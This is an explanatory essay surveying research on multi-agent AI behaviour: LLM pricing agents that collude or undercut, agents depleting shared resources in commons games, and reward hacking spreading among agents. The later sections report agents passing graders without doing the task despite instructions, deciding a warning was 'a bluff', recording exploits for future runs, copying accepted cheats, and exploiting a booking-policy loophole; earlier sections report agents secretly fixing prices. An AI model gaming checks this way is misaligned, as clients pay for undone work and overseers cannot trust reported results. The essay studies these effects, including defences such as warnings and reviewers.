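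Part of this effect has little to do with strategy. Without messages, two of the four models changed their action in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In one of the two, irrelevant text made switching about 7 percentage points less likely, compared with 13 for the partner's real message. Larger models may not switch this often, so the effect will probably differ in size for them. Its direction matches what Anthropic saw among its sellers, though in a market, cooperation between sellers comes at the buyers' expense.

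### Undercutting into bankruptcy

Agents can also fail in the opposite direction. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market with five firms over 365 days. Each day, about thirty customers each compared three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. Every firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overhead. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good.

Karten and colleagues ran this market three times with each of three models, for a total of fifteen firms per model. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut one another until they were selling below $1, and 13 of the 15 went bankrupt. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 10 went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged around three and a half times the unit cost. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt, and their price averaged $1.94.

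The overhead makes this market riskier for firms than Bertrand's. If the thirty customers spread evenly, each firm sells six units a day and needs a price of $1.33 to cover its costs. A price between $1 and $1.33 still earns something on every sale, so cutting to that level to win customers can look sensible on any given day, but it ruins a firm that stays there. The firms also priced below $1, losing money on each sale, which Bertrand's model gives them no reason to do. They could have gained from this only by outlasting the others and then raising the price. Some firms did outlast the others, but the bankruptcy rates suggest that it was a poor bet.

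Firms failed more often when customers compared more of them. When each customer looked at all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had instructions to keep their prices above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. Those instructions helped when customers compared fewer firms.

The pricing that counts as success here would worry a competition authority. Sonnet's firms kept their price at almost twice the unit cost for a year without any agreement, and Karten and colleagues describe this as a viable equilibrium. They did not calculate the game's equilibrium price, so it is unclear how much of the margin the firms needed and how much came from not competing harder on price. The welfare component of the paper's overall "economic alignment" score measures how many firms survive, so a group of sellers that agreed to charge $3 could do well on it.

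### Whether to call it collusion

Collusion ordinarily means a secret agreement, which describes what the agents that fixed minimum prices in Anthropic's private channel did. The word is harder to justify for agents that only watched one another's listings. Matching prices are not enough to show collusion, because in Bertrand's equilibrium both sellers charge $10 while competing as hard as they can. The price level also matters, as does what happens when a seller cuts the price.

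Researchers define collusion differently. Under Fish and colleagues' broad definition, algorithms collude if they learn to produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to do so. By that standard, the GPT-4 firms in the Cournot study colluded, even if by accident. Deshpande and Jacobson say the prevailing view among economists is stricter, and that it requires a mechanism that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

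One of Bichler and colleagues' runs shows that simple pricing behavior can be enough to raise prices. A language model competed with a rule that raised its price one step after every round with a sale and lowered it one step after every round without one. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as the rule. Ties split the customers, so the rule still made a sale and raised its price, and the model followed. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there. Buyers paid as much as if the sellers had used an agreement or a threat to keep prices high, although the rule included neither.

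Fish and colleagues looked for the stricter kind of evidence and found that their agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, then raise them back only gradually. This resembles punishment. But a seller that simply competes will often cut its price after a rival does too, as on the sandwich street, where a price cut by A strengthened B's reason to cut. This pattern alone therefore cannot distinguish punishment from competition.

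Their second test is more convincing. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. The new prices were substantially higher. Fear of a price war can therefore raise prices, but it is probably only part of the explanation, because just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

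Evaluations are probably most useful when they first report the price relative to the equilibrium, and refer to collusion only after finding an agreement or showing that agents punish deviations. Buyers lose the same amount whether or not the agents collude, but the remedy differs, because closing a private channel would stop an agreement but would do nothing about two agents whose prices drift upward together without one.

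### How much depends on the prompt, the model and the display

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximize long-run profit and differed only in a few closing lines. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents given the first prompt set much higher prices. They already knew what the second prompt mentioned, since they answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more.

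*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but prices were lower overall than in the original experiment. With the first prompt, prices exceeded the equilibrium in 76% of runs and the monopoly price in about 5%. With the second, prices exceeded the equilibrium in only 29% of runs, and the average price was below it. The original finding that prices rise under either prompt therefore did not hold for the new model.

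The time horizon stated in the prompt also affected how the agents played. When Yao and colleagues told them to consider only the current round, the agents moved to the equilibrium, as the theory predicts for a γ of zero. Play became unstable when the prompt left the horizon open.

Instructions against collusion have had mixed results. In Garra's runs, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not bring all of them down to the equilibrium. Subtracting the expected damages for overcharging from the agents' profits worked better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple request to avoid collusion pushed prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost and below the equilibrium. Each seller could have earned more by charging more, so the agents were obeying the request against their own goal rather than competing.

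Most of these experiments set a model against copies of itself, though some, such as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), mix models from different companies.

The information agents see can matter as much as their instructions. Bichler and colleagues first showed agents the full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices, and the agents priced differentiated products at roughly the monopoly level. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price cut the excess over the equilibrium price by about half, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Having agents answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Each version had five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

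The difference was largest in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full record and set a new price every round kept prices so high that buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade. Buyers received 95% when agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds.

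## Game models of an environment that agents change

In the markets of the last section, a seller that produced too much one day faced the same customers and costs the next. But someone who takes too many fish from a lake leaves fewer for everyone who fishes there next year, including themselves. In such an environment, an agent's action affects the others' future payoffs even if nobody reacts to it. Likewise, holding back is valuable even if nobody reacts, because it leaves more for later, but the agent has to share that benefit with the others.

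### Best responses from every state

The sellers' threats required memory, since each seller produced 22.5 units until somebody had produced more. A policy can also depend on the current state alone. For example, an agent might always catch a third of the fish in the lake, no matter who reduced the stock. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that depend only on the current state and are best responses to one another from every state.

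"Every" includes states that the agents never expect to reach. Suppose A's policy is to poison the lake if the stock ever falls below half. B then fishes carefully, the stock stays high, and A never carries out its threat. These two policies can form a Nash equilibrium, but it is not Markov perfect, because poisoning a half-empty lake would destroy A's own catch and A could do better in that state. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) points out that if an agent departs from its policy by accident, the policies in a Markov perfect equilibrium are still best responses from wherever the resource ends up.

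Amir and Nannerup (2000) explain in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* that an agent cannot gain by remembering the past if the other agents' policies depend only on the state. But if all the agents have memory, they can punish one another, which makes further equilibria possible.

### Two users of one lake

The standard example comes from Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*. A and B fish in the same lake, which holds a stock s, measured in thousands of tons. Each year they catch c_A and c_B, and what they leave grows into next year's stock:

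s' = (s – c_A – c_B)^α

Let α be 0.5, so next year's stock is the square root of what is left. If nobody fishes, the stock settles at 1, or 1,000 tons. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, so going from 50 tons to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. Next year's payoff counts γ = 0.95 times as much as this year's. The two users affect each other only through the lake, since neither one's catch affects the price of fish.

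Suppose B always catches the same share λ of the stock. A's best response follows in three steps.

1. **What a larger stock is worth.** If A also catches a fixed share, doubling the stock doubles A's catch this year, multiplies it by 2^α next year, by 2^(α²) the year after, and so on. A's total payoff rises by log 2 × (1 + αγ + (αγ)² + …), which equals log 2 / (1 – αγ). The value of a stock s to A is therefore V(s) = log s / (1 – αγ), plus a constant.
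2. **What A maximizes.** A leaves (1 – λ)s – c_A in the water. Its payoff this year plus its discounted continuation value is log c_A + [αγ / (1 – αγ)] × log((1 – λ)s – c_A), plus a constant.
3. **Where the maximum lies.** At the best catch, a little more fish is worth the same to A in the net as in the water. That requires 1 / c_A = [αγ / (1 – αγ)] / ((1 – λ)s – c_A), so A leaves αγ / (1 – αγ) tons for every ton it catches.

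With αγ = 0.475, A leaves 0.905 tons for each ton it catches. The same holds for B, so both catch the same amount c and the stock is c + c + 0.905c. Each catches 34.4% of the stock, and they leave 31.1%. In general, they leave a share of αγ / (2 – αγ).

If they instead maximize the sum of their payoffs, they choose c to maximize 2 log c + 2[αγ / (1 – αγ)] × log(s – 2c). They then leave 1.81 tons for every ton that each of them catches, twice as much as before. The share of the stock they leave is αγ, or 47.5%.

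The stock stops changing when s equals (share left × s)^α. For α = 0.5, the solution is simply the share left.

| | Share each catches | Share left | Steady stock | Yearly catch of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | 34.4% | 31.1% | 311 tons | 107 tons |
| Acting jointly | 26.3% | 47.5% | 475 tons | 125 tons |

Overfishing raises catches at first. If the two begin with 475 tons and each starts catching 34.4%, their catches in the first four years are 164, 132, 119 and 113 tons. They catch more than 125 tons a year for two years and less in every year after that.

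### Why each user takes too much

Suppose the stock is at 311 tons and A leaves one more ton in the water. By next year that ton has grown to about 1.6 tons. B catches 34.4% of the increase, which leaves 1.05 tons for A, worth one ton today at γ = 0.95. A therefore gains nothing by waiting, although the two together would have gained 0.6 tons. Acting jointly, they would let the stock grow to 475 tons, where an extra ton left in the water grows to only 1.05 tons by the next year.

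The waste arises because B catches more when there are more fish. Amir and Nannerup show this by removing B's response. If both users commit at the start to a fixed tonnage for every year, A can keep the whole benefit of the fish it spares, and the joint optimum becomes an equilibrium. Users therefore do better when they cannot react to the stock. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could require binding catch plans instead of negotiating quotas. However, the result depends on the stock growing predictably and on users affecting each other only through the stock.

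Patient users can also avoid overfishing if they can see and remember each other's catches, because each can then threaten to catch more if the other does. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) applies such threats to the same lake. Suppose each user catches the joint share as long as the other does, but after a violation both switch permanently to the larger share that users catch when they act separately. With α = 0.5, this threat deters violations if γ is at least about 0.55, which is close to the 0.53 threshold in the Cournot market. Both shares depend on γ, and at 0.55 the joint share is 36% and the separate share is 42%.

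Otherwise, the damage they do depends on how the resource grows. In the lake above, growth speeds up as the stock shrinks, so the fish never die out. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows at a constant rate. If that rate is 8% a year, users who decide jointly would leave 95% of the stock each year, and it would grow by 2.6% a year. Users who decide separately would leave 90.5%, and the stock would halve about every thirty years.

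### When depletion changes what pays

In the fishery, each user has a reason to exceed the joint share at every level of the stock. In other settings, depletion can reverse this incentive. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models a large population whose members either cooperate or defect and shift over time toward whichever currently earns more. The environment's quality, n, ranges from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full).

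In a full environment the members play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 1. In a depleted environment the two actions swap payoffs, so cooperating always earns more. In between, the payoffs are weighted averages. If x is the share of cooperators, the environment changes at the rate

dn/dt = n(1 – n)[θx – (1 – x)]

where θ is the speed at which cooperators restore the environment relative to the speed at which defectors damage it. With θ = 2, it improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

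The result is a cycle. Defection spreads while the environment is full and gradually depletes it. Cooperation then has the higher payoff and spreads, the environment recovers, and defection has the higher payoff again.

Whether the cycle lasts depends on four numbers. Let D_d and D_c be the gain from defecting in a full environment, against a defector and a cooperator respectively, and let C_d and C_c be the gain from cooperating in a depleted one. All four must be positive. The swings grow if

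D_d / D_c > C_d / C_c

and die down to a steady, intermediate environment if the inequality is reversed. In the example both ratios are 1/2, so each cycle repeats the last. A larger C_d helps to calm the swings, because it rewards the first members who cooperate in a depleted environment while most others still defect. If defecting pays more even in a depleted environment, cooperators disappear and the environment stays depleted.

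In this model, how fast the environment changes does not affect whether the cycle lasts. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* finds that it does when the environment also changes on its own, as a fish stock does.

The members of this population look only at current payoffs, so they never cooperate to prevent a decline. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) models players who meet repeatedly and can take the future into account. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b₁ in a good game or b₂ in a worse one. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round of either game. The players are in the good game only if both cooperated in the round before.

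Suppose both players follow the policy "cooperate if we both did the same thing last round, otherwise defect". Let c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2. The table shows what a player earns by following the policy and by defecting once and then returning to it.

| Round | No defection | One defection, game gets worse | One defection, game stays good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
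| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

From round four on, the payoffs are the same in all three columns, so a defection increases a player's total payoff if the game stays good, but not if it gets worse. In general, if players value later rounds as much as the current one, this policy is an equilibrium when 2b₁ – b₂ ≥ 2c, compared with b ≥ 2c in a fixed game. The easier condition applies only if mutual cooperation leads to the good game and mutual defection to the worse one.

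Hilbe and colleagues also simulated groups of four in which players copied more successful players. The players cooperated 90% of the time when any defection immediately damaged the shared resource, and 15% when the resource always stayed good. Slower damage gave results in between. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) find some games in which players cooperate only if they know the state of the environment, and others in which they cooperate most if they don't.

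### Learning while others learn

An agent that learns by trial and error needs its experience to remain valid. If both users of the lake are learning, the same catch by A from the same stock has different consequences this year than last year, and the policy that was best for A may no longer be.

In the fishery, A's best response is to catch 52.5% of what B leaves. If B catches the joint share of 26.3%, A should catch 38.7% of the stock. B's best response is then to catch 32.2%, which lowers A's best share to 35.6%. Each correction is about half as large as the one before, so both shares approach 34.4%. In Weitz and colleagues' example, cooperating is the best choice in a depleted environment, but as more members of the population cooperate, the environment recovers and defecting becomes better, so the population never settles as A and B do.

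Agents may also be unable to undo a mistake. In a game from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the resource is permanently lost if every agent defects in a single round at full stock, so agents that find this out by experience do so too late to save it.

*Kant-Q* (2026) measures how much agents lose by learning separately in a fishery. The setting comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether language-model agents can preserve a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, they can take 50 tons a month, or ten each, without reducing the next month's stock. Over a year, that comes to 120 tons each.

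Simple programs that learned separately kept fish in the lake for the whole year and caught an average of 113 tons each. They divided the catch unequally and overfished in 16% of cases, counting each agent in each month as one case. The proposed alternative learns a single action for all agents, and with it each agent caught the full 120 tons. No agent has to adjust to changes in the others' behavior, because they all change together. But this works only if the agents are in the same position and none insists on choosing its own action.

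Language-model agents usually adapt by reading about earlier rounds, and the order of those rounds can mislead them. In the participation game of Liu and colleagues, earlier outcomes should not matter in theory. But a longer record brought the GPT-5 agents' forecasts closer together and somewhat nearer to the equilibrium when prices had moved steadily in one direction, and it did not help when prices had moved back and forth.

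### Language models that share a resource

In the original GovSim experiments, only a few models kept the shared resource from running out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents that could not work out the long-term consequences of their harvests. That paper's own experiments add unequal power among agents, and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) adds norms that agents learn from one another. Newer models still exhaust resources they could have preserved.

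In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which depletion begins. Four copies of one model each had to maintain their own electricity supply for 24 rounds, without knowing how long the run would last. They could store energy, use less of it, and contribute to or draw on a shared reserve, but they could not communicate. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and renewed itself fastest when half full. Together, the agents needed 11 kWh a round from it. The researchers varied only the speed of renewal.

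When the reserve could renew at least 11 kWh a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved it. When it could renew at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. Over 93% of the resulting energy shortfall came in the second half of the run, so the agents mostly harmed their own later supply.

To see whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed a policy that maximized the group's total payoff, and an approximate equilibrium among self-interested users. Both preserved the reserve at γ = 0.95, so self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern. At γ = 0.90, however, the self-interested users drained the reserve about as badly as the language models did. The comparison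 is approximate because the computed users always stored, drew and saved constant fractions, whereas a Markov perfect policy could adjust those fractions to the level of the reserve. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion with Gemini but made no significant difference with the other two models.

The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment had a similar problem, since their millions of requests clogged the queue they all had to use next. Unlike an empty reserve, a queue can recover as soon as the requests stop, but no single agent gains by stopping first. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted with fewer requests, so the run shows that the agents wasted enormous effort but not how much work the excess requests prevented. The company suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, and expects the forum's success to depend on the agents'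 instructions and willingness to collaborate.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, placed groups of five agents in a fishery modeled on GovSim. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round for twelve rounds, and an agent that ran out of both fish and savings dropped out for good. All groups could talk, and some could also write laws, such as catch limits, as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. Rehm tested eight models, with five runs per model in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all twelve rounds and no agent starved, even if the group had voted to expel a member.

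| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking further | falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the stable lake is promising, but it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Agents without laws failed in almost half the runs there, even though the lake could supply much more than they needed. In the lake that shrank to 32.5, everyone could have survived by saving fish early, but the group had no margin for error.

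The catch alone could not support all the agents in the poorest lake. Extended reasoning raised success to 27.5%, and every group that succeeded this way had reduced its membership. Groups that started with a shared treasury of 100 units succeeded at the same rate, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Without such help, agents often proposed to expel someone and then voted the proposal down. When Rehm had models vote repeatedly on one such law, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% if the expulsion would come in a later round.

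## How one agent's exploit affects the others

The agents in the last section emptied lakes and energy reserves while staying within the rules, but an agent can also gain by getting around them. Other agents may then learn the trick from it, and the scores may no longer show who did the work.

An exploit is an action that earns payoff by using a flaw in the rules or the grading, contrary to their purpose. In reward hacking, an agent exploits the grader by passing the check without doing the task. An action isn't an exploit just because it harms others. A's price cut on the sandwich street cost B $90, but it wasn't an exploit, because markets exist partly so that sellers can compete on price.

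Rules often leave their purpose unstated, which makes some cases hard to classify. In a test of customer-service agents, a customer asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline did not allow changes to such tickets, so the test expected a refusal. The model instead upgraded the customer to a better cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. In its report on the model, Anthropic classified this as "policy loophole discovery". In its announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the company praised the "creative problem solving" but added that similar behavior could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

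If the airline bans changes in order to sell flexibility at a higher price, a customer who upgrades has paid that price and the airline has lost nothing. If it wants these bookings to stay fixed whatever the customer pays, the upgrade is an exploit. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of changing a booking, the model stopped looking for one. This suggests testing an agent by stating a rule's purpose outright and seeing whether it still looks for a way around the rule.

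### What an exploit costs the others

Suppose agents A and B share a pool of twelve tasks. Each task pays $10, takes an hour of honest work, and closes once an agent gets credit for it. A then finds a flaw that lets it pass the check in ten minutes without doing the work. In the first hour, A gets credit for six tasks and B completes one. B starts another, but over the next 50 minutes A gets credit for the four tasks that are still free and then for the one B is working on.

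| | Both honest | A exploits the flaw | Both exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pay | $60 | $110 | $60 |
| B's pay | $60 | $10 | $60 |
| Tasks actually done | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The exploit uses up what the agents share. B loses $50 because A took five tasks that B would have done. In the fishery, the extra fish still fed people, but here the client pays $120 for only one finished task.

Other agents can also learn the exploit. If B can read A's accepted work and copies the trick, each agent gets six tasks and earns $60, the same as when both were honest, but in a sixth of the time. The client then bears the whole loss.

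A's exploit also makes honest work less profitable for B. B earns $10 an hour when both agents are honest, but only about $5.50 when A exploits the flaw. If an hour of computing costs $6, B then loses money by working honestly. In this example, the exploit doesn't increase what B would gain by cheating. Before computing costs, that gain is $50 in either case, from $60 to $110 if A is honest and from $10 to $60 if A cheats.

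Whoever assigns the work can make the problem worse by favoring agents that exploit a flawed check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigned each coding task to one of four agents, based partly on their records of passing such a check. Several of the models used as managers chose an agent that had learned to cheat more often than they chose an honest version of the same agent.

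Finally, an exploit can spoil the measurement or lead to stricter rules for everyone. The first and last columns of the table show the same pay, although the agents did twelve tasks in one and none in the other. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,968 tasks from five tests of agents that work in the command line. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description.

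Such flaws distort comparisons because agents differ in how much they exploit them. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, reran the SWE-bench Pro test in a stricter setup that blocked several ways of finding the answers. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. The looser setup would have made Opus 4.6 look worse relative to the other two than it was.

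Stricter checks can also hurt honest agents. Hu and colleagues had a second model accept or reject each program. The reviewing models blocked most cheats, but even those that let through few or no cheats rejected some genuine solutions.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

Several of these effects appeared together in a Google DeepMind experiment on how a large group of agents collaborates. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, and *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe it in detail.

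The researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures, and the agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The agents could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Once an agent had credit for a problem, it closed to the others. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the grader would detect any attempt and give no credit.

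The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, while working around a formatting fault in the grader, noticed a more serious flaw that let a submission pass without proving the conjecture. It recorded the flaw in its notes for use in future runs. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found the false proofs and worked out the method. About 27 minutes after the discovery, the group had credit for all 34 remaining problems.

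| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and warned others, reported the flaw or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left |

The agents that switched to cheating gave two kinds of reason. One had seen false proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others had lost problems to cheaters while working on real proofs. If problems were taken at a steady pace and in random order, an agent that needed 20 more minutes at 12:15 had only about a one-in-four chance of finishing its proof before another agent took the problem.

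Many of the whistleblowers put some effort into their response. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in its own test file but did not use it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw to the organizers and left. Prover-beta alerted three other agents privately and refused to prove anything more until somebody restored order. Several whistleblowers and some of the converts suggested repairs to the grader.

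None of this stopped the cheating. The reports went to a feedback address that nobody read during the run, and the agents could not dispute a credit, remove a false proof from the library or penalize a cheater. Closed problems stayed closed, so an agent that heeded a warning could keep its own record clean but could not get any problems back. Clark reports that the DeepMind researchers recommend graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes. They do not recommend cutting communication, since the library and messages that spread the exploit also let agents discover and report it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that incidents outside experiments in 2026 have also borne out warnings about agents combining in ways nobody approved.

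In the honest phase, 100 agents solved 37 problems in 57 minutes, which is 0.39 per agent per hour. If the fourteen cheaters took all 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes, they got credit for 5.4 per agent per hour, fourteen times as many. The comparison is not like for like, however:

- The honest rate counts proofs, and the other counts credits for problems that nobody solved.
- The agents had probably solved the easier problems by 12:15, so honest work would have slowed down anyway.
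- The honest rate is an average over everyone, including agents that got nowhere. The cheating rate covers only agents that cheated, and treats all of them as cheating for the full 27 minutes. Spread over all 100 agents, it is 0.76, about twice the honest rate.
- The cheaters stopped only because they had run out of problems, so a larger pool might have given them a higher rate.

The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. But in every run, agents could see the method, see that it went unpunished, and lose problems to agents that used it. We therefore cannot tell from this case which of these factors contributed to the cheating.

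### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tries to isolate the causes through 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

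Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and shared a record of each teammate's program from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the cheat, because the team members had also read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid showed that statement to agents working alone, 44% cheated. The comparison with 4% has a different weakness. Agents may cheat more on some problems than on others, and those problems would produce more cheats both in the record and afterward.

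A later experiment avoids both difficulties by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's total rise was from 7% to 96%, so about 37 points came from the sentence and 52 from the planted cheat.

Marking the cheat as rejected in the record did not stop most agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, so deleting it might work better than labeling it, although Vaid did not try that.

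Chat warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. In a team with one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note placed in the record next to an honest agent's code had almost no effect. At DeepMind, the whistleblowers could only warn others after the grader had accepted false proofs, which is when the warnings Vaid tested were weakest.

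When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Whether the cheating carries over seems to depend mostly on the text still in the agent's context.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. Nothing in these networks carried an "accepted" label. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents kept silent, and reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

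The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this cheating. In the first round after its cheat, 11% of the free agents cheated, but its six neighbors make up only about 3% of the free agents, so most of the cheaters must have got the idea elsewhere. Copies of one model can arrive at the same trick independently, just as the eighteen agents chose the same branch name. On the second problem Vaid used, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a visible cheat does not always spread.

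### When a cheat dies out

To study what happens when agents pass code along, Hu and colleagues trained small open models on a coding test with known flaws until the models learned to cheat, then used two of them as sources of example code. Fourteen other models saw three, five or ten of a source's accepted programs for other tasks before writing their own. A program counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed check and failed a stricter one.

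The table shows how often five of these models cheated after seeing programs from the source they copied more. The last column covers only cases where the first attempt failed and the model could revise it after reading the error messages.

| Model | 3 programs | 10 programs | After feedback (3 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 26.6% |
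| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

This source's trick looked like ordinary testing code. The other source's trick was a bare command with no visible connection to the task, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in fewer than 20% of cases. The sources could also pass on their tricks without showing any code. When they wrote plans for other models to carry out, some of those models cheated, though they almost never did when an honest model wrote the plan.

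These results reverse the order of model families in Vaid's experiments, where every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Here, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most of the time and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did on its first attempt. Training may have changed between the model versions tested, since Claude Opus 5 already copied much less than 4.7. The tasks also differ, since Vaid's instructions described the forbidden behavior and offered a way to stop. Neither study supports a general ranking of companies. A low copying rate may also reflect a weak model's failure to understand the trick or make it work, rather than honesty.

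Whether a cheat spreads further depends on how much honest work circulates alongside it. Suppose a small share x of the accepted programs are cheats, and each new agent reads k programs. The probability that it sees one cheat is about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and u₀ the probability that an agent passes honestly when it has seen no cheats. For every u₀ honest programs, the next step then produces about kxθ₁ cheats, so the share of cheats is multiplied by

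R = kθ₁ / u₀

Like an infection, cheating grows from a small start if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is about 0.63 on easy tasks, which agents solve honestly 80% of the time, so a 4% share of cheats shrinks to 2.5% and then 1.6%. On hard tasks, which they solve honestly 30% of the time, R is about 1.67, and the same share grows to 6.7% and then 11%.

Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's accepted programs. Across all tasks, cheats generally made up a smaller share of the programs as agents added honest solutions. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, cheating often continued after the original source had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it increased, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. When several agents submitted solutions and another combined them, the final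 program was almost never a cheat if an honest agent's solution had also passed.

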